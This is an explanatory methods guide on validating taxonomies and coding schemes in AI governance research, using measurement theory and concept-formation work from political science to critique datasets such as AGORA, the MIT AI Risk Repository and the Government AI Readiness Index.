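# How to validate taxonomies and coding schemes in AI governance research

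## What these schemes are and what it means to validate them

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company rules and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers who study it have more documents than anyone can read closely, so they define categories of AI risk or regulation and apply them to the documents. They publish the results as counts, maps of gaps or rankings of countries. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories, often arranged in levels. A codebook contains the written definitions, rules and examples for deciding when a category applies. Each category in a codebook is a code, and the people or language models that apply the codes are coders. An index combines several indicators into a single score, often to rank countries.

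*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an April 2026 policy dialogue recommended more investment in shared taxonomies, including ones for AI incidents and for shifting terms such as "safety" and "security". But most people who see a count or a ranking never open the codebook behind it. Validating a scheme means looking for evidence that its categories and scores mean what users take them to mean.

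### An archive, a risk taxonomy and a country index

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University built it with researchers at Purdue University. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, describe its taxonomy of 77 codes in five domains: risk factors (such as bias), harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and fields of application (such as transportation). Coders read each document in full and decide whether each code applies anywhere in it. They count only what the operative text, which excludes preambles, states or clearly implies about AI.

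With other codebooks, the coder chooses among several values. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a codebook that gives each law or policy one row in a table and covers the public bodies involved in a separate table. For each body, the coder picks one of three descriptions: created for AI, older but with an AI mandate, or older with no formal AI mandate. The codebook had reached version 14.5, which suggests that a first draft needs a lot of rewriting once coders apply it to real documents.

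The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks instead of documents. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier frameworks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) adapts two existing classifications into two taxonomies. One records what causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The other, the Domain Taxonomy, has seven domains and 24 subdomains, ranging from unfair discrimination to risks from many AI systems interacting.

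Researchers can also turn a taxonomy of risks into a codebook for laws. An MIT project scored more than 1,000 AGORA documents on how fully each covers the 24 subdomains. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) then analysed the 684 that came from US federal authorities between January 2020 and January 2026.

The example of a country index here is the Government AI Readiness Index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights publishes every year. According to a summary by the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais, the 2025 edition has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars, including Policy Capacity, AI Infrastructure and Governance.

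### Four levels between an idea and a number

Political scientists met the same difficulties long before AI governance existed as a field, above all when they tried to score countries on democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, separate four levels in such work:

- The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word.
- The *systematized concept* is the particular meaning that a researcher adopts, usually in an explicit definition.
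- *Indicators* are the procedures for scoring. A rule for classifying documents is an indicator just as much as a statistic is.
- *Scores* are the results for particular cases, whether numbers or categories.

On this account, measurement is valid when researchers can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the systematized concept. Disputes over the background concept fall outside measurement validity.

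That exclusion helps separate two kinds of criticism. Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. A critic who finds the score too high may think the index misapplies its own definition, which evidence about Mexico can settle. Or the critic may think the definition leaves out something essential to democracy. In that case more evidence about Mexico won't help, because the disagreement is over which definition suits the purpose. Critics of AI governance datasets often don't distinguish between the two complaints.

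AGORA's code "Evaluation", one of its governance strategies, gives a good view of what can go wrong at each step down.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, observes that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), evaluation and assurance interchangeably. Anyone who wants to count evaluation requirements therefore has to choose a meaning. AGORA's published definition covers requiring or encouraging "the systematic evaluation of AI systems", or of broader systems and processes into which AI is directly integrated. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) is narrower and excludes impact evaluations, which measure a system's effects after release. Both choices are legitimate, but a definition can still fail if it gives too little detail to guide anyone or departs too far from what readers expect. AGORA's is open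 to some criticism on both counts. It uses the word "evaluation" to define evaluation, and it puts a legal duty to test and an encouragement to test under one code.

To help coders apply the definition, AGORA's codebook adds a sample passage and a list of keywords that may signal the code, including "audit", "assess", "test", "metric" and "monitor". The sample comes from a provision that requires the US Secretary of Defense to set "performance objectives and accompanying metrics for the incorporation of artificial intelligence" into military platforms and operations. On a plain reading, those metrics would track how well the department is adopting AI, not whether an AI system works or is safe. The passage fits the code under the definition's clause about broader processes, but a coder who learns the code from this sample will learn a wider concept than the word "evaluation" suggests. A failure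 of this sort affects every document in the archive.

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, analyzes 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 and finds that evaluation is among the most common strategies. One provision it quotes orders the Coast Guard to "regularly assess available unmanned maritime systems" for possible use in its missions. The evaluation code fits this provision under AGORA's definition, but a reader who takes "evaluation" to mean safety tests or bias audits will misinterpret the score, even though it is correct.

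The classification of another quoted provision is harder to defend. The provision directs the Defense Department to streamline how it sets equipment requirements and to find a quick way to check whether commercial products meet its needs. The quoted text doesn't mention AI. The Observatory files it under conformity assessment, which it describes as testing whether a *deployed* AI system meets expectations set beforehand, but the provision seems to concern products the department is still considering. This doubt is about how one case was scored, and rereading the full section could resolve it.

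A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how extensively a document covers a subject. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, coders now usually work through a document segment by segment, and the document receives every code that applies to any of its segments. A long act with one clause on testing therefore gets the same score for testing as an act entirely about testing. Hung and colleagues instead use a three-point scale: no coverage, a brief mention, or explicit governance measures, typically at a paragraph's length or more. For nearly every risk subdomain, fewer than half of the documents that mention it get the top score.

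The results of classifying cases can lead researchers to revise their definitions. Adcock and Collier describe how scholars of Latin America noticed that some governments with free elections were classified as democracies even though the military kept control of whole areas of policy. The scholars improved the measure by adding to their definition the condition that the elected government must have real power to rule. AGORA could make a similar change by separating tests of AI systems from studies of whether an agency should acquire them.

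### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent coding of the same material gives the same result. Validity is how well the scores reflect the concept they are supposed to measure. People confuse the two because reliability is easier to quantify.

Suppose two coders must mark which of ten legal provisions require someone to test an AI system. Five provisions order an agency to "assess" how many staff need AI training. The other five require developers to demonstrate, before release, that their system performs as intended, but contain none of the codebook's keywords. Both coders rely on the keywords, which include "assess", so they mark the five provisions about training and miss the five about developers. They agree 100 percent of the time but misclassify every provision. Their count of five is still correct, so checking the published total would not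 reveal the errors. Only someone who reread the provisions with the concept of testing in mind would notice them.

Methodologists disagree about whether unreliable scores, meaning scores with a lot of random error, can still be valid. Some say they can, because the errors may cancel out on average, and others say they can't. The stricter view is stronger for yes-or-no codes, where random errors can bias the total. If 50 of 1,000 documents require evaluation and a coder gets one document in ten wrong at random, the coder will on average find 45 of the 50 and wrongly add 95 of the other 950. The total is then 140, nearly three times the true number, even though the coder doesn't favor either answer. This problem is worst for rare codes, and many of the codes that interest AI governance researchers are rare.

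The word "validated" can be misleading in these datasets. In AGORA's files, it means that a second coder has reviewed the record and settled any disagreements with the first. This helps catch mistakes, but like the agreement test that the AGORA team ran on 21 documents, it bears mainly on reliability rather than validity, because both coders work from the same definition, sample passage and keywords.

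### What each use demands

How much validation a scheme needs depends on how people use it. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains to developers as a checklist for design reviews, and to auditors as a foundation for objective standards. They also state that they have not formally studied whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with the taxonomy. Reliable sorting matters little for the checklist, because engineers who file a risk under different headings have still discussed it. It matters more for audits, because auditors who file a risk differently may disagree about whether the same company passes.

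**Finding documents** is the least demanding use. Arnold and colleagues had in mind users like a legislative aide who wants precedents for a testing requirement. The aide will read whatever the archive returns, so a wrong hit wastes only a minute, but the aide may never find a relevant law that lacks the code. A broad code like "Evaluation" suits this work well. To validate it for this use, researchers need to sample documents without the code and count how many should have had it.

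**Describing a field** is harder, since readers of a published count don't check the documents for errors. They need to know how often the coders err, in which direction, and what the corpus (the collection of documents coded) leaves out. Hung and colleagues find that federal AI documents cover finance and healthcare less than public administration and national security, although a panel of 272 experts rated both finance and healthcare as highly vulnerable to AI risks. They warn that this finding is about attention in documents and does not show that either sector lacks adequate governance. The AGORA archive excludes laws of general application, such as securities regulation and civil rights law, so a bank's AI system may be subject to many laws that were never coded. Under the scoring rules, a document that sets up oversight bodies also gets no credit for "governance failure" unless it describes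 how such structures might fail. The data can therefore show what AI-specific documents discuss, but identifying gaps in the law would require evidence from outside the corpus.

**Testing a causal claim** also requires a code that doesn't have the supposed effect built into it. Adcock and Collier give the example that researchers who ask whether democracy goes with economic equality must keep equality out of their definition of democracy. Suppose someone used AGORA to ask whether evaluation requirements reduce AI incidents. "Monitor" is one of the keywords for the evaluation code, and laws that order monitoring probably increase the number of recorded incidents. The requirements could then appear to increase incidents when they had only improved record-keeping. Coding errors must be unrelated to the outcome too. If coders find more codes in longer laws, and richer countries write longer laws,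 an apparent effect of regulation may be an effect of wealth.

**Ranking countries** is the most demanding use of a scheme. The concept has to mean the same thing in every country, and a difference in scores has to be larger than the error in them. For comparisons over time, the concept also has to stay the same. According to *Data Critique*, a page on a UCLA project site, the 2024 Oxford Insights index measured how ready governments were to implement AI in public services, using 40 indicators in three pillars. ComplexDiscovery reports that the 2025 edition measures the extent to which a government can harness AI to benefit the public. In Adcock and Collier's terms, Oxford Insights changed both the systematized concept and the indicators. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* nevertheless reported that Egypt had "advanced 14 positions", from 65th of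 188 countries to 51st of 195, with its score rising from 55.6 to 57.5. Egypt's government may well have become more capable in that year, but the two scores cannot establish this because they measure different concepts.

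## Defining concepts so that they cover the same thing in every country

The same term can mean different things in different countries. In 2023 the British government published its "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contains no legally binding requirements. The European Union's AI Act is also called AI regulation, but companies that break it face financial penalties. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares AI laws and bills from five jurisdictions, uses these two examples to show how much policies with the same label can differ. It warns that citizens who mistake voluntary guidance for law may trust AI products more than they should. A researcher who gives Britain and the EU one point each for "AI regulation" also treats voluntary guidance as if it were binding law.

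Political scientists use the term "concept stretching" for applying a concept to new cases by making its meaning vaguer. Sartori described it in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). The number of states had grown from about 80 in 1946 toward 150, and scholars were trying to describe all of them in a vocabulary developed for the West. Most had taken the easy option of loosening their terms until they fitted.

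### Climbing and stretching

Sartori's remedy starts from the distinction in logic between a term's *intension*, the properties something must have for the term to apply, and its *extension*, the things that have those properties. Removing a property from the intension usually enlarges the extension, because more cases then fit the definition.

Researchers can make a concept cover more countries by explicitly dropping one defining property at a time and keeping the rest as precise as before. In an example that Sartori takes from the sociologist Neil Smelser, someone who wants to compare civil services finds that the term is useless for societies without a formal state. "Administration" covers more societies because it drops the link to the modern state, and "staff" covers still more. Sartori calls this sequence a ladder of abstraction. The bottom level contains descriptions that fit a single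 country, such as an account of French state employees. The middle level contains classes for comparing fairly similar countries, and the top level contains universal categories.

Stretching a concept adds cases without removing any property from its definition. For example, a researcher may define regulation as binding rules but count the British principles as close enough. Nobody can then tell which properties the cases share. Sartori objects that this makes the concept vaguer, and that people mistake the vaguer concept for a more general one.

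For the broadest concepts, Sartori asks whether the researcher can say what the concept does *not* cover. The "group" theory of politics, which had many followers in the 1950s, fails this test. Its supporters never said what a non-group would be, so the category applied to everything and no observation could show that it didn't fit. According to Sartori, the researchers who took up the theory worked with concrete, intuitive ideas of a group, so their findings had little connection to the theory. The test also works well on codebooks. If the people who wrote a code can't name a plausible provision that falls just outside it, coders will have to draw the line themselves, and they may draw it differently for each country.

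Sartori also argues that a finer scale cannot fix a vague concept, because we can compare how much of a property two things have only after establishing that both have it. On the three-point coverage scale that Hung and colleagues use, a statute and a failed bill with identical wording would get the same score, although only the statute binds anyone. The scores can therefore rank documents by how much they discuss a risk, but someone who reads them as degrees of regulation has not first established which documents regulate at all.

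### When the cases share no single property

Sartori's ladder works for concepts whose members all have the same defining properties, but many useful concepts have members that don't. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, give a hypothetical example with six cases and six properties, where each case has five of the properties and lacks a different one. A researcher starts with case A, which has properties 1 to 5, and defines the concept by those five. Case B lacks property 5, so the researcher climbs the ladder by dropping it from the definition. Case C lacks property 4, so the researcher drops that too. By case F, the definition has no properties left and the concept looks worthless, even though any two of the six cases have four properties in common.

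Collier and Mahon borrow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term *family resemblance* for this pattern. They recommend looking at all the cases together before dropping anything, and then explaining why the properties belong together. This explanation is easy to skip, but without it almost any set of overlapping things could pass as a family.

They also point to work in which the defining property differs by country. A study of political participation in five countries used party membership as one measure of participation in four of them. In the United States, where party membership meant something different, the researchers counted involvement in election campaigns instead.

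Goertz and Mahoney (2004), in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, put these structures into a form that a codebook can use. In the classical definition each property is necessary and all of them together are sufficient, so the properties are joined by a logical AND. In a family resemblance definition, a case needs any *m* of *n* properties. They write this as

Y = min(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, 1)

where Y is membership in the concept and each X is worth 1/*m* if the property is present and 0 if it isn't. If a case needs two of four properties, each one counts for 0.5. A case with two properties reaches 1 and is a full member, and so is a case with all four, because the formula caps the sum at 1. A case with one property gets 0.5 and falls short. The choice of *m* can decide which countries are in, so researchers need to state it and defend it.

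Goertz and Mahoney separate this from *substitutability*, where several means can produce the same condition. In their example, labor movements were incorporated into politics by political parties in some countries and by the state in others. Enforcement of AI law is similar. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* lists criminal charges, fines and temporary injunctions as types of sanction. A codebook could require enforceability for every country's law and accept any of the three as proof. The definition would then join its main conditions (AI-specific, binding and enforceable) with AND, and the types of sanction with OR. A researcher who instead awards one point per type of sanction would rank a country with three weak sanctions above a country with one effective sanction.

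### Adjectives that add and adjectives that subtract

When a term doesn't quite fit a new case, researchers often put an adjective in front of it. Whether this helps depends on the type of category. Collier and Mahon treat authoritarianism as a classical category, so "bureaucratic authoritarianism" has every property of authoritarianism plus some of its own. If a country only marginally fits the longer term, the researcher can avoid stretching the term by dropping the adjective.

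Democracy works the other way round, because it is what they call a *radial* category, which has a central case that combines several properties and variants that have only some of them. In the conventional central case of "mother", for example, one woman provides half the child's genes, gives birth, raises the child and is married to the father, while a stepmother or a birth mother meets only some of these conditions. With a radial category, researchers avoid stretching the concept by *adding* an adjective, because calling a country an "electoral democracy" is a smaller claim than calling it a democracy.

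*Democracy with Adjectives* (Collier and Levitsky, 1997) uses the term *diminished subtypes* for variants of a concept that lack one of its defining properties. It compares Britain, the United States and Guatemala in the mid-1990s. Under a common minimal definition of democracy, which requires contested elections, full suffrage and civil liberties, Britain and the United States qualify and Guatemala probably doesn't. The broader concept "electoral regime" covers all three countries but hides the difference between them. "Illiberal democracy" covers only Guatemala and identifies what was missing. This improves on Sartori's ladder, where a researcher must choose between avoiding conceptual stretching and drawing finer distinctions. *Different Types of Deficient Democracies* (Lauth, Schlenkrich and Lemm, 2021) also concludes that subtypes formed by removing properties have conceptual advantages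 over those formed by adding them.

In AI governance, some subtypes are full members of their category and others are incomplete, but their labels look alike. "Generative AI regulation" is regulation with a narrower subject, whereas "voluntary AI regulation" is not binding and "proposed AI regulation" has not been enacted. A dataset with a "type of regulation" column could easily contain all three labels, and anyone who added up the column would count full and incomplete members together.

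The strategy has critics. Scholars described Colombia between 1958 and 1974 as a "restricted", "controlled" or "oligarchical" democracy, until the political scientist Bruce Bagley rejected all these labels and classified it as a kind of authoritarian regime. Similarly, the British principles could count as voluntary regulation, or as guidance that is not regulation at all. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* takes the second view and reserves "regulation" for binding law. Because the disagreement is about the definition, codebook authors should choose one before coding starts and apply it to every country's guidance.

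Researchers can also tighten the definition, as scholars of Latin America did when they required that a democracy's elected government have real power to rule. Collier and Levitsky call this *precising* a definition. Other scholars don't always accept the change. Some scholars of Brazil wanted to require a degree of social equality, which would have excluded Brazil, but few others agreed. In AI governance, a researcher might require that regulation apply across all sectors, which would include the EU's AI Act but exclude China's rules for particular technologies. The researcher would need a better reason for this requirement than that most people think of the EU's act as the model.

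### Counting "AI regulation" in seven instruments

The table below applies three properties to seven instruments. Most of the statuses come from *Comparing Apples to Oranges* and are as of 2025. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, confirm that the EU act is binding and that the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary.

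| Instrument | Written for AI | Text imposes legal duties | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, in stages |
| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US: Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Yes | No: President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Yes | Yes | No: before the lower house in 2025 |
| UK: pro-innovation approach | Yes | No | No |
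| US: NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | No | No |
| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row is there because much American AI regulation isn't in AI-specific laws. For example, the Federal Trade Commission has explained how the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a company uses an AI system to deny someone a loan, a job or a home.

| Definition of "AI regulation" | Instruments | Jurisdictions that have it |
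|---|---|---|
| Written for AI, imposes duties, enforceable | 2 | EU, China |
| Written for AI, imposes duties | 4 | EU, China, US, Brazil |
| Written for AI | 6 | EU, China, US, Brazil, UK |
| Imposes duties, enforceable | 3 | EU, China, US |

Dropping two properties from the definition triples the number of instruments counted. The definition in every row is legitimate, and a researcher who moves from one to another and says so is climbing the ladder. Reporting six instruments while letting readers assume the definition in the top row would be stretching the concept.

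The United States has no AI regulation under the strictest definition. It qualifies if the definition no longer requires enforceability, but only because of an order that is no longer in effect. If the definition keeps that requirement but also covers laws that aren't specific to AI, the country qualifies because of a law about credit reports. A map based on either of these looser definitions would show the United States as "regulated", but for unrelated reasons.

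A family resemblance rule gives another answer. If an instrument needs any two of the three properties, five qualify, all except the British principles and the NIST framework. But an instrument that imposes no duties can't be enforced, so any instrument with two of the properties must impose duties. The rule therefore means "imposes duties, and is either written for AI or enforceable". *The Many Roads to Rome*, a paper on how family resemblance concepts are built, includes such mixed structures among its three types. Here it would be clearer to state in the definition that an instrument must impose duties than to leave this implied by a two-out-of-three rule.

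Legal status is the property that most often causes problems. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* sets out to cover only binding instruments, but only two of its five cases, the EU act and the Chinese measures, were binding when it appeared. The US order was no longer in force, and neither the Brazilian bill nor Canada's AI and Data Act, which seemed permanently stalled, had become law. However, the selection rule admits frameworks that are "nearing implementation", and the taxonomy records adoption as a separate item. The paper also defends including the US order, which wasn't ordinary legislation, on the grounds that it obliged developers of large models to report the computing power they used.

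ThinkTech's *AI Policy Tracker*, by contrast, still listed the US order as active at its last review in April 2026, 15 months after the order was revoked. A single status such as "in force" can also be too coarse for an act that takes effect in stages. According to the *AI Governance Handbook*, EU institutions provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the deadline for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Giving the whole act one status would hide a delay to some of its most demanding rules. Researchers should therefore record the date of each status and, for acts that take effect in stages, the status of each main part.

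### What counts as AI

Whether an instrument counts as "written for AI" depends on how the researcher defines AI. China issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media such as deepfakes) in 2022, and on generative AI services in 2023. A researcher who defines AI as generative services would count one of these, while one who includes all algorithms that learn from data would probably count all three. The EU has a single act that covers many uses, so the broader definition could triple China's total without changing the EU's. Under either definition, the counts are a poor measure of which jurisdiction regulates more.

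The problem also arises within one country. According to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Adding the property "enacted" to the definition removes nearly nine-tenths of the count. The bills cover subjects ranging from deepfakes and biased decision-making systems to AI that escapes human control, yet journalists call all of them "AI legislation". In *Comparing and Miscomparing*, Sartori (1991) uses the term "cat-dogs" for lumping together things that can't be compared. This is most dangerous for researchers looking for causes. The forces that lead a state to ban deepfakes in election campaigns may have little to do with those that lead it to regulate hiring software, and a regression on the total number of AI laws would mix the two. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest sorting legislation by,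 among other things, the harm it addresses, which would at least separate these cases.

Researchers could measure how much the choice of definition affects country rankings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* records which of ten technical terms each document in AGORA uses to set the scope of the systems it covers. Researchers could recount the documents under several definitions, each based on a different set of terms, and publish the range of results. If a country's rank changes a lot from one definition to another, the ranking is mostly a result of the definition. The recount would still miss documents that AGORA excluded because its screeners didn't consider them to be about AI.

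### "Hard law" that is not law

The same MIT project offers an example of a definition that was not applied as written. It sorts AGORA's documents into hard law, soft law and other instruments. It defines hard law strictly, as obligations that bind the parties and that courts or administrative authorities can enforce. Soft law consists of guidelines, declarations and standards that people follow voluntarily.

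Under this definition, an unpassed bill can't be hard law, since no court would enforce it. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only 43 percent of its "Hard Law" documents are enacted. Another 46 percent are defunct and the rest are proposals, so about 57 percent currently bind nobody. Some of the defunct documents may once have applied, like the revoked US order, but most are probably failed bills, since the archive is made up largely of proposals.

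The likely cause is that the project uses a language model to classify the documents, and a bill contains the same "shall" and "must" as a statute. The bill's text doesn't show whether the legislature passed it. The code therefore seems to capture whether a document is *written as* binding law. That concept is useful for studying what legislators want, but "binding in form" would be a better name for it.

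Users can already correct for this by filtering on legislative status, which the map records separately. Quoting the hard law figure without that filter would overstate the amount of law more than twofold. The error could be worse in comparisons between countries. If the archive's American documents are mostly bills and its foreign ones are mostly enacted laws, an unfiltered count would inflate the American total and leave the others nearly correct.

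### "Evaluation", required or encouraged

AGORA uses one code for both required and encouraged evaluation. Under Sartori's rules, this is a legitimate move up the ladder of abstraction, because the definition explicitly drops the property "mandatory". Extending the code to broader processes is closer to conceptual stretching, because the clause that does so gives coders little help in deciding what *isn't* evaluation.

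A concept properly broadened to cover every country can still produce a poor comparison. Suppose one government passes ten laws that require developers to test their systems, and another issues ten guidelines that suggest it. Both get a count of ten. Filtering for enacted hard law would remove the guidelines, but a binding statute can also contain a clause that merely encourages testing. Coders therefore need to record whether each provision requires testing or only encourages it.

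Manita and Amari show that coders can separate requirements from recommendations in practice. They scored six open-source software organizations' policies on contributions made with AI from 0 to 5, giving an optional provision 2 and a mandatory one at least 3. The Apache Software Foundation recommends that contributors label AI-generated code, so it gets 2 for disclosure. OpenInfra adopted the same label but made it compulsory and added checks during review, so it gets 5. A code that treated requirements and recommendations alike would have given both organizations the same score.

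Their scale also has a weakness, which Sartori's point about degrees helps explain. Moving from 2 to 3 depends on whether a provision is mandatory, but moving from 3 to 4 depends on whether it also addresses AI agents that act without a human. A policy that explicitly addresses such agents but only makes recommendations has no obvious place on the scale. AGORA could avoid this problem by keeping "Evaluation" as it is and adding a field that marks each coded provision as "required" or "encouraged". The legislative aide looking for precedents could ignore the field, and a researcher comparing countries could report the counts of required and encouraged provisions side by side.

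## Testing whether the categories are principled and complete

A good definition of "AI regulation" or "AI risk" doesn't guarantee good categories within it. Categories can overlap, which leaves coders to choose between them by taste. They can also leave out something that belongs in the field.

### One basis of division at a time

A set of categories is principled if it has one basis at each level and its makers can give a reason for that basis. Suppose a researcher sorts AI laws into "hiring", "healthcare" and "facial recognition". Hiring and healthcare are fields of use, but facial recognition is a technology, so a law on face scans in job interviews belongs in two categories. The researcher can fix this by recording each law's field and technology separately.

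Overlap between categories does no harm for some uses. AGORA's coders apply as many of the 77 codes as fit a document, which helps a legislative aide looking for precedents. Overlap becomes a problem when each item must go in exactly one category, for instance when a company wants a single department to be responsible for each risk, or when published percentages should add up to 100.

The MIT AI Risk Repository contains both kinds of division. Its Causal Taxonomy classifies risks separately by cause, intention and timing. Its Domain Taxonomy mixes bases. "Malicious actors & misuse" groups risks by who causes them, "Discrimination & toxicity" by the harm they do, and "AI system safety, failures & limitations" by where the fault lies. A chatbot that helps a terrorist design a weapon fits the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons, but it also fits "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which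 Slattery and colleagues define as including weapons development. Two coders could disagree about such a risk even if both read the definitions correctly.

The reason for choosing a basis for the categories also matters. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) sorted 831 measures for reducing AI risks from 13 documents. They tried five bases: the stage of risk management, the stage of an AI system's life cycle, who acts, which risk the measure addresses, and whether it targets the technology or human behavior. They chose a mixture of life-cycle stage and target because it accommodated the most measures, and after three rounds of revision they could classify 815 of the 831.

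Fit is a weak reason for choosing categories, since broad ones will fit almost anything. The mixture also allowed categories to overlap. A rule that gives outside auditors access to a model could go under "Testing & Auditing" or "Third-Party System Access". A regulator who wants to know who has to act would probably prefer the division by actor, even if it left more measures unclassified.

### A procedure for building a taxonomy

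Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that 30 of them didn't identify how their authors had arrived at the categories. Their own method begins with a formal definition:

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Here T is the taxonomy and each D is a dimension, such as "who or what caused the risk". Each C is a possible value of that dimension, such as "human" or "AI", and every dimension must have at least two values. Every object has exactly one value in each dimension, so the values within a dimension must be mutually exclusive and cover all cases.

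The Causal Taxonomy meets this definition only because each of its dimensions includes the value "Other". Adding "Other" makes any dimension exhaustive, so readers should check how many risks fall into it. In the version with 65 frameworks, 20 percent of risks were coded "Other" for cause, 25 percent for timing and 31 percent for intention. Much of this reflects the source frameworks, which often don't specify whether a harm is intended. Still, comparing the intentional risks (34 percent) with the unintentional ones (35 percent) leaves out nearly a third of the database.

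A codebook like AGORA's can also meet the definition if each code counts as a dimension with two values, present and absent. It would then have 77 dimensions, whereas Nickerson and colleagues suggest seven plus or minus two as a possible limit.

The method has seven steps:

1. Choose a *meta-characteristic*, the broad property from which all the categories must follow. It depends on the purpose. For a taxonomy of computers, it would be hardware and software performance if the users care about processing power, and the ways people interact with the machine if they care about what they can do with it.
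2. Choose the conditions for stopping.
3. Decide whether to start from objects or from ideas. Researchers with plenty of data but little knowledge of the field should start from objects, and those with the opposite problem from ideas. Those who have neither should go and study the field first.
4. In an inductive round, take a sample of objects. In a deductive round, propose dimensions without looking at any objects.
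5. In an inductive round, find properties that follow from the meta-characteristic and differ between the objects. In a deductive round, look for real objects that have each proposed property.
6. Create or revise the taxonomy. After an inductive round, this means grouping the properties into dimensions.
7. Check the stopping conditions. If any of them fails, return to step 3, with the same approach or the other one.

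Nickerson and colleagues try this on mobile phone applications, taking the user's interaction with the application as the meta-characteristic. Their first round covers voice calls, messaging and mobile TV, and produces two dimensions: whether the interaction happens in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. Mobile TV, for example, is real-time and one-way. The round does not meet the stopping conditions because it added dimensions and many applications remain to be examined, so the next round covers five more, including navigation and advertising.

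The meta-characteristic is probably the most useful part for AI governance because it requires researchers to commit to a purpose before they see which categories are convenient. But the purpose has to be specific. Saeri and colleagues wanted a common frame of reference for everyone from researchers to industry leaders, an aim too broad to determine which of five bases to use.

### Which stopping conditions other people can check

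The method has eight conditions labelled objective and five labelled subjective. The labels are a little misleading, because outsiders can check some of the objective conditions only if the researchers kept good records, but can turn some of the subjective ones into tests.

| Condition | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| *Objective* | |
| The researchers examined all objects or a representative sample | A list of the objects and the sampling method |
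| Every category contains at least one object | The coded data |
| No dimension repeats another | The definitions, plus some judgment |
| No category repeats another in the same dimension | The definitions, plus some judgment |
| No combination of categories repeats another | Nothing more, if the two conditions above hold |
| The last round added no dimensions or categories | A record of each round |
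| The last round merged or split no dimensions or categories | A record of each round |
| The last round merged or split no objects | A record of each round |
| *Subjective* | |
| Concise | A limit on the number of dimensions, set in advance |
| Robust (tells objects apart well enough) | Objects that ought to differ, to see whether they do |
| Comprehensive | A new random sample to classify |
| Extendible | Mostly the authors' judgment |
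| Explanatory | Mostly the authors' judgment |

The conditions about the last round are easy to meet by accident, because a researcher who looks at five more documents of a familiar kind will probably add nothing and can then stop.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) applies all 13 conditions to a taxonomy of people and groups who might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The taxonomy has six attributes, such as financial capacity and time horizon, with 29 tiers in total. Zhang judges that it meets every condition, but several of the answers are weaker than the conditions require. For the representative sample, Zhang cites a review of the literature on threats, not a list of actors. To show that every category contains an object, Zhang relies on "plausible" types of actor.

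The claim that tiers don't overlap is also questionable. In the organization attribute, the lowest tier includes clusters of up to four people, and the next tier starts at roughly four. Whether the group has a leader should separate the two, but the public record on a four-person cell may not reveal that. The tiers also allow 12,500 unique combinations. One is an organization with more than 100 members, under $1,000 and less than a day to act, and it is hard to imagine a real group that fits this description.

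Zhang supports some attributes with real cases. The financial tiers, for example, draw on an analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe. Nearly all of those plots fall in the two lowest tiers, and Zhang describes the top tier as preliminary. A stronger test would be to give two analysts the files on the 40 plots and compare the profiles they write.

Even a taxonomy that passes all 13 conditions may be useless. Nickerson and colleagues consider the five subjective conditions necessary but not sufficient for usefulness. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is a tautology.

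### How the MIT project arrived at its subdomains

Slattery and colleagues built their taxonomies from existing ones. They searched academic databases using inclusion rules they had set in advance, asked the people who wrote the documents they found to suggest more, and followed citations backwards and forwards, which gave them 43 documents. They then used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers pick the existing classification that fits their material best, sort everything into it, and change the categories wherever something doesn't fit. They repeated this until the categories could accommodate the risks in the database.

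According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version in August 2024 had about 770 risks. Three later updates added 13, 9 and 9 frameworks, which supplied more than half of the entries now in the database. The announcement of the latest update doesn't say who coded the nine new frameworks or whether a second person checked the work. Users need this information because a change of coders could look like a change in the risks that people write about.

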